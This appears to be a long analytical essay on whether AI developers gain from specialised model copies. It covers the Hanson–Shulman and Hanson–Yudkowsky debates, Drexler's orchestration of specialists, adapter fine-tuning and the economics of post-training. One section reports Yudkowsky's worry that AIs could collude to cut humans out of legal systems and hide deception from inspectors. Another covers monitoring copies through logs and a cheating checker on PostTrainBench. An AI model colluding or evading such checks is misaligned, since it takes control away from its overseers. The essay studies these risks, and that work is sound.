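Unlike these economists, Robin Hanson was writing about copies. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he responds to Shulman's prediction that competition would favour groups of emulations whose members sacrifice themselves for a common aim. Hanson agrees that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, but doubts that shared values would secure most of them, since agents with identical values can still coordinate badly. For example, two loyal generals who can't communicate may both march to defend the same town and leave another undefended.

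Hanson also argues that shared values are hard to maintain. Values may not be easy to separate from the rest of a mind. When the parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of work. This unintended change of a specialised copy away from the original is called *drift*. Hanson suspects Shulman of instead imagining a mind's values as a small file, which a large system could store in every part with almost no effort.

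Shulman's solution was to replace each copy after a short time with a fresh one from the same saved state. Hanson objects that this would greatly reduce innovation. Copies given different tasks would adapt to them, and there might be no easy way to merge their adaptations into one mind. The single version that did best on average might be much worse at each task than the best emulation for that task. An owner who allows only one trusted version therefore gets generalists, and would have to let the copies diverge to get specialists.

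Hanson also expects little from selecting for loyalty. Genetic and cultural evolution have long been adapting people to work in loyal teams, so making human minds even more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the same gains more cheaply. An emulation could agree, before it was created, to start life with certain resources and to end when it could no longer support itself. Emulations would need a legal system anyway to protect them from copies of other people, and extending it to copies of the same person would add little cost. Under this arrangement, a population of copies could be expert in every field without acting as one agent. Hanson therefore objects mainly to the claim that the group would be unified, and much less to the claim that it would be capable.

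Firms would probably train one emulation intensively for some range of tasks and then use copies of it for all the work in that range. In a note added to the post, he concedes that those copies would agree on values more easily and so coordinate a bit better, but he sees no reason to expect this to produce much more coordination on larger scales.

Hanson's main evidence is that species and human organisations enforce shared values much more successfully in small groups than in large ones. That is a fair warning, but no species or company has been able to copy its members exactly or restore them to an earlier state. His evidence comes from separate organisms, and copying might make shared values easier to maintain. His point about merging doesn't depend on this evidence, but it is a conjecture about minds that nobody has built.

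### Would AIs need less policing?

Hanson had debated a related question with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008, in blog posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky wrote that if people were truly selfish, the economy would collapse or have to spend vastly more on policing itself. Hanson replied that economists understand quite well how selfish agents cooperate, and that the extra policing would be modest.

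Yudkowsky answered that he had meant selfish agents with a human attention span. An investor can't watch every manager and adviser, so some can get away with serving themselves. An AI could monitor all its investments at once and read the source code of its advisers. Yudkowsky feared that this would let AIs easily cooperate to cut humans out of their legal systems. Hanson's response did not address the point about attention, but he had already noted in the original post that AIs could reveal their internal workings to prove that they were honest. He added that this might only move the deception to an earlier stage, since a mind can sincerely hold a belief that a self-serving process produced. Inspectors might also need a record of how the belief arose.

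Today's language models match Yudkowsky's description only in part. A developer can log everything an instance writes and have other instances read the logs, which no employer could do with 200,000 people. But nobody can read a model's intentions from its weights the way a programmer reads source code. Comparing two files will prove that two instances run from the same weights, which gives copies a basis for trust that people don't have. Once a developer fine-tunes one of them for surgery, the files differ, and comparing them can't show whether anything besides its surgical skill has changed.

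In a 2011 in-person debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky raised Shulman's view that a firm whose emulations ran 10% faster would soon control the market. Hanson argued that a team seldom takes over a whole market through one advantage, because it is hard to be better at many things at once. Yudkowsky conceded that the faster firm might not take over in practice, but only because markets are inefficient. A group of specialised copies would test Hanson's claim, since it is meant to be better at many things at once by giving each one to a different copy.

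### Which costs copying can remove

Coordinating human specialists is difficult partly because people take years to train, have conflicting interests, often leave and communicate slowly through speech. Other difficulties come from the work itself, because its parts depend on one another, the relevant knowledge is scattered and some decisions have to be consistent. Copying removes or reduces the first kind of difficulty. For Patel's prediction of almost no miscommunication to hold, copying would also have to reduce much of the second kind.

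Training is the clearest case, but making it easier also reduces the benefit of specialising. In Becker and Murphy's model, workers gain by specialising because their time for learning is limited. An AI that can learn many fields gains less from working with specialists. If θ falls from one half to one tenth in the example, with λ at 1 and the other numbers unchanged, the best team has one member.

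Becker and Murphy describe a human version of this. Some economists who work on legal questions also take law degrees, which saves them from coordinating with lawyers. Fewer health economists take medical degrees, because these require a much greater investment. For a developer, adding law to a model's training may require so little extra investment that one copy can be both economist and lawyer. How far this can go depends on whether the two fields compete for capacity in the network.

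Conflicting interests are harder to assess. Workers in a large team have more reason to shirk, because each receives a smaller share of what the team produces. Becker and Murphy argue that altruism made an extensive division of labour easier in traditional families, since relatives who care about one another are less tempted to shirk or to demand a larger share. Copies that cared only about the common task would be even less tempted. But this holds only while specialist training leaves their aims intact, which Hanson doubts. Conflict can also arise without selfishness. If a developer trains one copy to write software quickly and another to find faults in it, each may do what it was trained to do and still make the other's work harder.

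When an experienced employee resigns, the firm loses years of knowledge and has to train a replacement. A model's general skill is stored in its weights, so each new instance starts with it. But for knowledge of a particular project, a new instance still depends on the notes that earlier ones left. If they didn't record why a team rejected a design, the new instance may propose it again.

A person speaking at 150 words a minute would need more than three hours to read a 30,000-word report aloud, whereas a language model can read one in seconds. This makes each exchange much faster, so λ should fall. But the recipient still has to work out what the report implies for its own part of the job. If 100 copies all send one another such reports, each receives 99 of them, nearly three million words, most of which it probably doesn't need.

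Some costs come from the work itself, first of all when its parts depend on one another. A heavier aircraft engine may need a stronger wing, which adds weight, so the aircraft needs more thrust and perhaps an even heavier engine. The wing and engine specialists have to exchange proposals until the design settles, even if both are copies of one model. Faster messages shorten each round but don't remove the dependence. Dividing the work better might remove it, as when historians choose self-contained periods. Giving both parts to one instance might also remove it, if that instance has enough working memory and knows enough about each part.

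Becker and Murphy cite the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument about local knowledge. Nobody has all the knowledge that an economy uses, but prices let people act on what others know without learning it themselves. When copper becomes more expensive, a builder has reason to use less of it without knowing why it is scarce. Copies start with the same knowledge but see different things as soon as they begin work. An instance ordering spare parts, for example, doesn't hear the rattle in a pump that another instance is watching.

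The first instance can report the rattle almost instantly, but it has to recognise that the rattle matters to another instance. It could avoid that judgement by sending everything, but then the recipient would have to find the one useful line among millions. Copies may do this better than people, because an instance can ask what it would want to know in the other's place, and its guess should be good if the two still think alike. That guess becomes less reliable as the instances specialise.

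Some decisions also have to be compatible with one another. Two instances of a booking agent could each sell the last seat on a flight, even if both are loyal to the airline and act sensibly on what they know. Identical copies have some advantage when any common choice will do, such as whether to measure in metres or feet, because they are likely to make the same choice without discussion. This doesn't help with the seat, where the problem is that both instances choose to sell it. The airline needs a shared record that one instance can update while the others wait.

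This kind of waiting limits how much a larger group can achieve. Suppose a tenth of a project consists of decisions that each depend on the one before. Even if unlimited copies could do the other nine tenths instantly, the group would finish at most ten times as fast as one instance working alone. Adding copies would not shorten the sequence of decisions, though making each copy faster would.

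## Two rival views: separately built specialists, and one model without variants

Both sides of the dispute over copying picture one AI and its specialised copies. Two other views reject that picture. The first is that many organisations will build specialised models for their own fields, with no single model as the parent of the rest. The second is that developers hardly need specialised weights, because a strong generalist with the right instructions, notes and tools can do a specialist's work.

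### Drexler's arithmetic

Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written about advanced AI for many years, argues for separate specialists in *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025). He starts from the computation needed to train a language model, which is roughly proportional to the model's number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text it learns from. To get the most from a given amount of computation, developers increase the text in proportion to the model's size, so a model ten times as large learns from ten times as much text and takes about a hundred times as much computation to train.

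Under this rule, the budget for one model of 500 billion parameters would instead train 100 models of 50 billion each, or 10,000 models of 5 billion each. The table shows that this arithmetic is correct, and gives training text and running costs relative to the largest model.

| Number of models | Parameters in each | Parameters in total | Training text for each | Computation to run each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
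| 1 | 500 billion | 500 billion | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 50 billion | 5 trillion | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| 10,000 | 5 billion | 50 trillion | 1/100 | 1/100 |

Together, the small models can hold 10 to 100 times as much information, and each produces 10 to 100 times as much output for the same running cost.

This result depends on training each small model on less text. Developers often train small models on much more text than the rule prescribes, because a better small model saves money every time it runs. If a 50-billion-parameter model were trained on as much text as the 500-billion one, it would cost a tenth as much to train, rather than a hundredth. The budget would then pay for only ten small models, with the same total number of parameters as the large one, though each would still be cheaper to run.

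Specialists also have to duplicate some knowledge. Suppose each one needs 20 billion parameters for language, common sense and basic science. A hundred models of 50 billion would have 3 trillion parameters left for their specialities, about six times as many as the large model. But a model of 5 billion couldn't hold the common knowledge, so the version with 10,000 specialists suits only jobs that need little general knowledge. Most of Drexler's examples of very small models do jobs of this kind. He puts the strongest models for speech recognition at about 2 billion parameters or fewer, and those for controlling robots at about 100 million or fewer.

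He expects specialised knowledge to need a lot of room because of how knowledge is organised. A compact core of general principles is surrounded by specialised domains, each with its own core and narrower domains. Medicine, for example, includes cardiology, which includes the study of the heart's electrical rhythms. If going deeper means learning ten times as much, a single model has to be ten times as large and costs a hundred times as much to train, while ten times as many specialists would cost only ten times as much.

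In this view, large models still serve as *orchestrators*, which divide a task among other models or instances and assemble the results. They would interpret the request, track the context and select the queries for smaller models, which would supply the depth. Drexler concludes that generality becomes a specialised role. He compares the orchestrator to the main contractor for an aircraft, which draws on specialised suppliers. The contractor has to know enough about engines to order the right one, but not how to make one.

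### The costs Drexler concedes

Drexler admits that specialised models have had limited results so far, and blames two non-computational obstacles. One is the difficulty of making a good specialist. Somebody has to decide where specialisation is worthwhile, choose the training data, judge the outputs and recognise what the model can't do. People with this expertise work mostly in hospitals, universities and engineering departments, and few of them know how to train a model. AI companies have concentrated on skills they can judge themselves, especially programming. They have found it easier to spend more on one large model than to organise hundreds of collaborations with outside experts.

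The other is the overhead of coordination. An orchestrator has to choose the right specialist, pass on the relevant context and manage the order of the work. Drexler grants that this overhead has often cancelled the benefit of specialising.

He thinks AI is now removing both costs. An AI assistant can help a cardiologist choose training data and design tests, and AI systems can increasingly direct other AI systems. Lower coordination costs would make finer specialisation worthwhile, as Becker and Murphy's model implies. But the same progress may reduce the benefit of specialising. An assistant that knows enough cardiology to help build a cardiology model may already be able to answer many of the questions the model was meant for.

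Drexler's evidence doesn't settle which effect is larger. His main example is Biomni, a biomedical system from Stanford in which a language model directs 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Only some of the software packages contain neural networks, so Biomni fits his view no better than it fits the view that one generalist with good tools is enough. His claim that industry is rapidly adopting orchestration relies on an AI-written summary. He says he did not check the summary, and he tells readers not to cite its details as facts.

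### Comprehensive AI services

Drexler (2019) made an earlier version of the argument in *Reframing Superintelligence*, before large language models were well known. He proposed "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of AI systems that could together do any task, including developing new services. The collection would be generally intelligent even if none of its members were.

He argued that people want AI for particular services, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that no service needs every ability. Organic chemistry and financial management depend little on each other, so separate systems can learn them at the same time. A chemical company needs both, but the manager who coordinates its chemists and accountants needs only a small part of what they know. A single system that did all this work would have to divide it in the same way internally, where the division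 would be harder to inspect.

One of Drexler's examples was a translation system with thousands of small networks called experts. Another part of the system sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. During training, the experts came to specialise in different features of grammar and meaning without being assigned them. This shows that specialisation can be useful even within one apparently indivisible task, but one developer trained all these experts together as parts of one network, so it doesn't show that separate organisations should build the specialists.

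Drexler also wrote that it was hard to imagine what generalisation by a single system across all human knowledge could mean. Within a few years, single language models could discuss both organic chemistry and accounting. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, he acknowledges that he had no idea how strong and general such models could become, but maintains that the broader picture still holds. He may be right, but the intuition that one system couldn't cover so many fields has proved unreliable.

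In 2019, Drexler proposed a way to match tasks to services. He pictured all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together, and each service as a tile that covers some region of it. A computer could represent tasks and services as lists of numbers and look for the service nearest to a given task. According to Drexler, an existing algorithm could find 100 near neighbours among more than 10 million entries in milliseconds. Finding a service would therefore be quick once the task had the right position in the space. But if a pump fails and nobody knows whether the cause is corrosion or a software error, it is hard to work out where in the space the problem belongs.

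Drexler claimed that society could get the practical benefits of a single general agent without building one. He still thought people would probably build one unless someone actively prevented it, partly because many want to. He also thought AI services would make this easier.

### Aiming for fast adaptation

Goldfeder, LeCun and their co-authors defend specialisation with the arguments about limited resources described earlier. They also propose a new goal for AI research, "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which is an AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills, since a list of skills to test would never end.

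This goal requires much less than being good at everything at once. A system might have no welding skill today and still meet the definition if some training could make it better than any human welder. Goldfeder and colleagues think such a system should learn general knowledge from unlabelled data and contain a "world model", which predicts the results of possible actions so that the system can plan. They doubt that one architecture will suit every task, and criticise the field for concentrating on models that generate text one piece at a time. They think small errors accumulate in such models as the output gets longer.

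The proposal is close to the escape argument, because if one system could quickly learn any useful task, its owner could copy it and have each copy learn a different one. The result would be a single AI with specialised copies, as Patel and Shulman describe. To avoid this conclusion, Goldfeder and colleagues need their further belief that fast adaptation takes a variety of models. They support it by pointing out that the brain is "a system of systems". But the parts of a brain grow from one genome and stay in one head, so the comparison is little evidence on whether different organisations should build the parts of an AI.

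### Who would hold power

If copying works as its proponents expect, whoever controls the best generalist can also produce all the specialists. If specialists are built separately, a hospital could own the best cardiology model and a university the best model for designing materials. Drexler expects this to widen participation and make AI systems easier to supervise, since people could monitor and restrict a dangerous ability that is confined to a separate component.

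Diversity would also help AI systems check one another's work. Drexler argued in 2019 that independent checks depend on differences between systems. The shared background that helps copies understand one another may also give them the same blind spots. If a copy trained in surgery overlooks a drug interaction, a second copy reviewing its plan may overlook it too. A model from another maker might catch the mistake, although models trained on much of the same text may still share many errors.

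However, separate ownership brings back conflicts of interest. For example, the owner of the only good cardiology model could threaten to withhold it to get better terms. Power could also become concentrated in a less obvious way. Drexler warns that an orchestrator could direct enormous AI resources while having few capabilities of its own. A regulator who tested only the orchestrator might find nothing dangerous. Hospitals and universities that make their specialists by fine-tuning a company's generalist also depend on that company, though Drexler expects that AI assistance will eventually let them train models from scratch.

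Many small developers would also be harder to regulate. By Drexler's figures, training a 5-billion-parameter model takes one ten-thousandth as much computation as training the 500-billion-parameter one, so a rule that applied only to very large training runs would not cover it. He accepts that restrictions on computation would become less effective, and thinks limiting AI development would become a less promising way to make AI safe. He would put more effort into using AI for security.

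### One generalist for every job

The other view is that one generalist is enough, and that most of these specialists will be obsolete soon after they are built. Its clearest named advocate is Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. In *Head of Claude Code*, a February 2026 interview with Lenny's Newsletter, he advises developers to bet on the more general model rather than fine-tune tiny models for everything. According to the transcript published by Versolexis, he also advises them to give the model tools and a goal, and let it work out the steps.

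Cherny says he once tried to find out why Claude Code was using more and more memory. While he studied the records with specialised software, a newer colleague asked Claude Code to find the cause. According to the Versolexis transcript, Claude Code wrote a small analysis program and found the fault before Cherny did. A generalist that can make its own specialised tools has less need of specialised weights. But this is one anecdote from a company that sells general models, and it concerns programming, where such models are strong.

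He also says that the software that developers build around a model may improve its performance by 10% to 20%, but that the next model wipes out the gain. Product Tapas, a newsletter, summarises another interview in which he says his team can either build a feature or wait a couple of months for a model that doesn't need it. This advice is about features and strict workflows, not specialised weights, but the reasoning is similar. That reasoning also counts against elaborate instructions and notes, which may become obsolete just as quickly.

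Cherny bases his advice on *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, which he takes to mean that more general models always beat more specific ones. Goldfeder and colleagues accept the essay but take it to mean that methods that make good use of more computation tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a field. As computation grows, researchers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but the system will still do better if it concentrates on proteins. On this reading, developers should not build in their own expertise, but the essay doesn't settle how many fields one model should cover.

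Cherny's stronger claim needs another reason, and he suggests one. According to Versolexis, he says that Claude has become better at programming partly through training in other areas. If training in one field regularly improves performance in others, a model trained on everything has an advantage over one trained only on programming. He does not say how large this effect is, and he also credits training specific to programming.

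### OpenAI's coding models

Companies have acted on the one-generalist view more than they have argued for it. OpenAI is the best example, though it has changed its mind more than once. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its dedicated coding model Codex again, folding it into GPT-5.5* reports that the company shut down its original Codex coding model in 2023 in favour of general models. It reused the name in May 2025 for a new coding model based on its general model o3. The last separate version, GPT-5.3-Codex, came out in early February 2026.

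The next general model, GPT-5.4, overtook the coding specialist within about a month. Vaughan (2026) reports in *gpt-5-codex* that the software developer Simon Willison observed on 5 March that GPT-5.4 beat it on all relevant benchmarks. In April, Willison (2026) quoted Romain Huet of OpenAI confirming that "there's no separate coding line anymore".

This is good evidence that a specialist's lead can be short, but weaker evidence that specialist training is unnecessary. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in a forum post in *GPT-5.4 Pro and Thinking are here!*, the new model incorporated the coding capabilities of GPT-5.3-Codex. So OpenAI appears to have put the specialist's skill into the generalist, not merely made a generalist that no longer needed the specialist. The company also kept developing its Codex software, which gives the model tools for programming.

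The comparison also does not show whether further training on programming alone could have made GPT-5.4 even better at programming. Testing this would require comparing it with a specialised copy of itself, not with an older specialist. OpenAI's decision not to sell such a copy suggests that it expected too little gain to justify a separate product, but it may also have had commercial reasons, such as the convenience of offering one model.

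How often new generalists appear also affects whether specialising pays. Suppose a specialised copy costs $1 million to make and saves its owner $300,000 a month. The owner loses $400,000 if a better generalist replaces the copy after two months, but gains $800,000 if the replacement comes after six. The owner may be able to reuse the training data and tests on the new generalist, which would make the next specialised copy cheaper.

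If all instances share one generalist's weights, they can't diverge through specialist training, and nobody has to merge their weights. But power would remain with the few companies able to train the best generalist, and large projects would still need many instances to coordinate.

### Where the four views part

The case for copying, the case that costs return in the organisation, and these two rivals disagree on four questions:

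1. **What does a specialised copy cost, and what does it gain?** Supporters of copying need specialist training to be cheap enough to repeat for many fields. Drexler expects so much benefit from depth that separate small models can pay for themselves. Cherny expects the next generalist to erase most of the gain.

2. **How far does a specialised copy drift?** Patel's firm depends on copies that keep their common aims and understanding as they specialise, whereas Hanson expects values to change along with skills. Drexler's specialists differ from the start, so his system has to work without a common character.

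3. **Can developers merge specialised skills back into one model?** If they can't, Patel's copies can't pool what they learn through the weights. The one-generalist view also depends on this if its generalist gets its skills from specialists, as GPT-5.4 apparently did. Researchers can test it by comparing merged specialists with one model trained on all the fields together. Drexler can leave his specialists separate.

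4. **Do AI systems coordinate more cheaply than human specialists?** Patel expects almost no miscommunication between copies, while the economists' argument implies that some costs come from the work itself and will remain. Drexler needs orchestration to be cheap even between models from different makers. A single generalist avoids some handovers, but only on jobs small enough for one instance.

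## What it takes to make a specialised copy, and what it gains

A developer needs the fewest resources to make a specialised copy by giving an instance its own instructions, notes and tools. Training an adapter usually takes more, and training all the weights takes the most. The table compares the three methods for a model with 8 billion parameters on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

| Method | What changes | How long the change lasts | One-off cost | Variants on one chip |
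|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, notes and tools | What the instance reads and can use | As long as someone supplies them | Writing and testing them | As many as there are sets of instructions |
| Adapter | A small set of added weights | Until someone removes or retrains it | Training, on slightly more hardware than running the model takes | About 180 |
| Full fine-tuning | All the weights | As long as the copy exists | Training, on roughly ten times the hardware that running the model takes | Up to four |

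### Instructions, notes and tools

Every variant made this way can run from the same model, but each instance has to process its instructions as well as the task, so long instructions slightly increase the computation each task needs.

A few worked examples can help a weak model a great deal. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested four small base models, which had learned to continue text but had not yet been trained to act as assistants. The seven tests covered mathematics, science, programming, health advice, creative writing and function calling (writing a correct command for another program). The models' weighted average score was 7.5% without worked examples and 18.1% with them. School arithmetic rose from 20% to 45%, but function calling rose only from 1.5% to 1.7%. Part of the improvement probably came from the format, since the models without examples also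 had to answer in a chat format that was new to them.

A stronger model can benefit too. *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes a workflow for AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. The agents had to train the same four base models and were scored on the trained models' average result. The workflow gave the language model GLM-5.2 a library of more than 300 research papers and split the job between three instances. One proposed a change to the training, another carried it out and a third worked out why the result had improved or worsened. GLM-5.2 scored 39.0 this way, against 31.7 with the same weights in Claude Code, a general programming tool.

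Cherny claims that the next model wipes out such gains. In this result, the workflow added 7.3 points, while the score rose by 9.0 between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which both used OpenAI's Codex software. So waiting for the next model could gain about as much as building the workflow, although a developer could also use the next model in the workflow.

### Adapters

A layer of a neural network multiplies a list of inputs by a table of weights, W. An adapter corrects W as follows:

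W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here A and B are the adapter's two thin tables, r is its *rank*, and α is a constant that scales the correction. A reduces the inputs to r numbers, and B turns those into a correction for every output. For example, if a layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a rank-1 adapter reduces the inputs to one number and uses it to adjust all the outputs in fixed proportions. A higher rank allows more varied corrections. B starts at zero, so the copy behaves exactly like the original until training begins.

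For a table with m inputs and n outputs, an adapter of rank r has r(m + n) weights, compared with mn in the original. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports that an adapter on all layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, has about 3 million weights at rank 1 and 700 million at rank 256. These are about 0.04% and 9% of the number in the original model.

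The formula also explains why one machine can serve so many adapters. For inputs x, the layer's output is Wx + (α/r)B(Ax). A server can calculate Wx for a legal question and a surgical one in the same batch, then add a different correction to each. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table and a rank of 32, calculating the correction adds less than 2% to the number of multiplications.

Memory then limits how many specialised copies a chip can hold. At two bytes per weight, Llama-3.1-8B takes up 16 gigabytes, so an 80-gigabyte chip could hold four separately fine-tuned copies, leaving 16 gigabytes of working memory for the text they are processing. A rank-32 adapter has about 88 million weights and takes up about 175 megabytes. With one copy of the original model and 32 gigabytes reserved for working memory, the same chip would have room for about 180 adapters.

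An adapter's small size is of little use if it learns much less than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, compared the two using adapters from rank 1 to rank 512. It searched separately for each method's best learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The best rate for adapters was about ten times that for full fine-tuning, so using one rate for both could easily have favoured either method.

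Adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of worked examples. When the examples contained more information than the adapter could hold, learning slowed and the adapter fell behind. This happened sooner at lower ranks. Adapters also did worse in some cases when each training step used a large batch of examples, and a higher rank didn't help. An adapter on only the attention layers, which pass information between words, did worse than one of almost the same size on the other main layers.

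In reinforcement learning, even a rank-1 adapter was enough. Thinking Machines Lab explains this by how little information the scores contain. In one experiment, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. If each score records only whether an attempt was right, the whole run supplies about 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter has nearly ten times that many weights.

The experiments with worked examples measured how well the model predicted text, not how well it did a job, and those with reinforcement learning covered only mathematics. The later *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the reinforcement learning experiments to science, programming, following instructions and using office tools, with two models, of 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained in each field. Adapters of rank 32 came within 1.4 points of full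 fine-tuning on every test, and sometimes beat it.

So for reinforcement learning on small models, there is good evidence that a developer can use an adapter and lose little. The case for adapters is weaker when a copy has to learn many new facts, such as the statutes and case law of a country that barely appeared in its original training, because that is closer to the situation in which adapters run out of capacity.

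Adapters save less computation than their size suggests. According to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines results, training an adapter takes about 67% of the computation of full fine-tuning. A training step has three parts of similar size: running the network, tracing its errors back through the layers, and calculating a change for each weight. Using an adapter avoids most of the third part but not the other two. In reinforcement learning, the saving in time is smaller still. Wu and colleagues found that adapters mainly saved memory, because the model spent most of each step generating its attempts.

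### Training all the weights

Full fine-tuning needs much more memory than running a model, because the training software also stores several numbers for each weight, including ones that track how to change it next and how it changed recently. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that full fine-tuning usually takes ten times as many chips as running the model does.

The compute needed to train a copy also depends on what it learns from. If a developer already has worked examples, the model only has to process each one a few times. In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate its own attempts, which are often long.

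Wu and colleagues had the model answer each problem 16 times and compared each answer's score with the average for that problem. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 are right. The average is 0.25, so each right answer is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to those differences. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are right, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. This kind of training can therefore strengthen an ability only if the model already succeeds some of the time.

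Each specialised copy trained for 300 steps of 128 problems, making 614,400 attempts in total. This took 412 to 1,847 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) per copy, and the copies gained 3 to 25 points on tests in their own fields.

### When specialising pays for itself

Let F be the one-off cost of specialising a copy, N the number of tasks that all instances of it will do, and c the cost of running it on one task. The cost per task is

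c + F/N

F includes people's time as well as computation. N counts only the tasks done before the owner replaces the copy.

Rank and colleagues put the price of renting an H100, a widely used AI chip, at $2.50 to $3 an hour. In one of their runs, an AI agent trained a small model to write short Python programs in 9 hours and 20 minutes on one H100. At $3 an hour, renting the chip cost $28, and the agent itself cost $4.62, so F was about $33. Wu and colleagues' most expensive copy, an 8-billion-parameter model trained in mathematics, took 1,847 hours, which would cost $5,541 at the same price. This is likely an overestimate, because they used H20s, a less powerful chip that probably costs less to rent.

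Suppose a large generalist costs 5 cents per task and a small specialised copy does the same work equally well for 1 cent. The copy saves 4 cents per task, so its owner recovers F after F/0.04 tasks. The third row of the table adds an invented $100,000 for experts to prepare examples and tests.

| What F pays for | F | F/N at 1,000 tasks | F/N at 100,000 tasks | F/N at 10 million tasks | Tasks needed to recover F |
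|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ten-hour run by an AI agent | $33 | 3.3 cents | 0.03 cents | almost nothing | 825 |
| Reinforcement learning in mathematics | $5,541 | $5.54 | 5.5 cents | 0.06 cents | about 139,000 |
| The same, with $100,000 of expert work | $105,541 | $105.54 | $1.06 | 1.1 cents | about 2.6 million |

Even at the cost in the third row, a specialised copy would be a good investment for a bank that answers 10 million customer questions a year, but a bad one for most small organisations. Patel's example was a laboratory with its own way of preparing slides. If it examined 2,000 slides a year and a specialised copy saved it 50 cents on each, recovering $5,541 would take five and a half years, by which time a newer generalist would probably do the job without special training. The laboratory would do better to give a generalist written instructions and a few labelled slides. A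 $33 training run, however, would pay for itself after 66 slides. Patel's objection therefore depends on specialising remaining expensive, and would be much weaker if AI agents could do it reliably.

In a human profession, each new member costs another F. Suppose a cardiologist costs $500,000 to train and sees 100,000 patients over a career. Training then costs $5 per patient, however many cardiologists are trained. If a specialised copy also cost $500,000 but did the work of ten cardiologists, F/N would be 50 cents, and if it did the work of 10,000, F/N would be a twentieth of a cent.

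A person's training stays useful for longer. A cardiologist may practise for 30 years, whereas a developer may want to specialise each new generalist model as it appears. Repeating the $5,541 training every six months for 30 years would cost $332,460, though many instances could share that cost.

### What computation does not buy

The $100,000 in the table may matter more than the computation. A developer can rent chips by the hour but often can't buy good examples, a reliable verifier or real-world feedback at any price.

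Wu and colleagues had between 10,229 and 50,000 training problems in each field, and a verifier for each. They took these from existing collections. A developer who wanted a copy for maritime insurance disputes would probably have to start by collecting cases and paying lawyers to say which arguments were good.

Quality can make up for quantity to some extent. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, trained models to train other models, using 1,240 recordings of stronger models doing that job. They kept a recording only if the work avoided certain common mistakes and the resulting model had improved. On a shorter version of the test that Rank and colleagues devised, their larger model scored 53.3, compared with 30.7 when they checked recordings only for mistakes and 26.1 when they checked only for improvement. A recording with a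 good result evidently isn't always a good example, because an agent can get a good result by luck or despite poor methods.

Making a specialised copy also requires a way to tell good work from bad. Gao and colleagues searched research papers and an existing collection of tests for tasks that a program could set and score, and found 547 candidates. They got 315 to run and kept 281. The rejected tasks included those on which a language model acting as judge gave very different scores when it judged the same work again, and those too easy or too hard to show a difference between models. General questions made up 31.7% of the final set, while finance and sociology had only small shares. The selection favours fields in which researchers have already published tests, so a model trained on it gets most of its training in fields where work is easiest to measure.

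Mathematics and programming have quick, reliable verifiers, but creative writing, management and public policy don't. A developer can use a language model as the judge, as Rank and colleagues did for creative writing and health advice, but the model's judgements may not match what readers enjoy or patients need.

Distillation is another way round the problem, since a strong teacher model can supply good answers even if no program can score them. On PostTrainBench, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used a larger teacher in 10 of its 28 runs, six of them for creative writing or health advice. This works only when a suitable teacher exists, and there is no particular reason to expect a copy that merely imitates its teacher to surpass it.

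In other fields, real-world results reliably show whether an answer was right, but they come slowly or only once. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, and can learn from thousands of forecasts, but an engineer who designs a building to survive earthquakes may wait decades for one. Medicine is harder still, because a doctor can't treat the same patient in 16 different ways and compare the results, as a model can with 16 attempts at the same mathematics problem. Simulations help where they are accurate, as they often are for electronic circuits, but they help much less with patients, juries and markets.

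Developers have already trained their generalists heavily in programming and mathematics, so a specialised copy may have less left to gain there. It may have more to gain in fields where work is hard to score, but copies are hardest to train in those fields. This complicates the argument that an AI can escape the tradeoff by making specialised copies.

### Whether AI agents can do the specialising

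PostTrainBench measures how well an AI agent can train a model for a given purpose. The agent receives one of four base models, one of seven tests as its target, internet access and ten hours on one H100. It has to find its own training data and write the software. It may use almost any method, but it must not train on the test questions or submit a different model. A language model checks for signs of cheating, and a run that breaks the rules gets the original base model's score. The overall score combines all 28 pairs of model and test, and gives more weight to tests on which ordinary assistant training brings smaller gains.

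In the $33 run, the agent was Claude Opus 4.5 and the base model was Gemma-3-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters. The untrained model solved none of the 20 programming problems in the agent's first test. The agent collected 203,178 examples and started training, but training was too slow and timed out. With less than four hours left, the agent cut the set to 20,000 examples, and the trained model solved 28.7% of 150 problems. A last round with 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3%. The agent recovered from a serious planning error without human help, but the error used up more than half of its time.

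| Agent or comparison | Score |
|---|---|
| Base models without worked examples | 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1 |
| Base models with worked examples, no training | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 |
| GLM-5.2 with the three-role workflow | 39.0 |
| The makers' own assistant versions | 51.1 |

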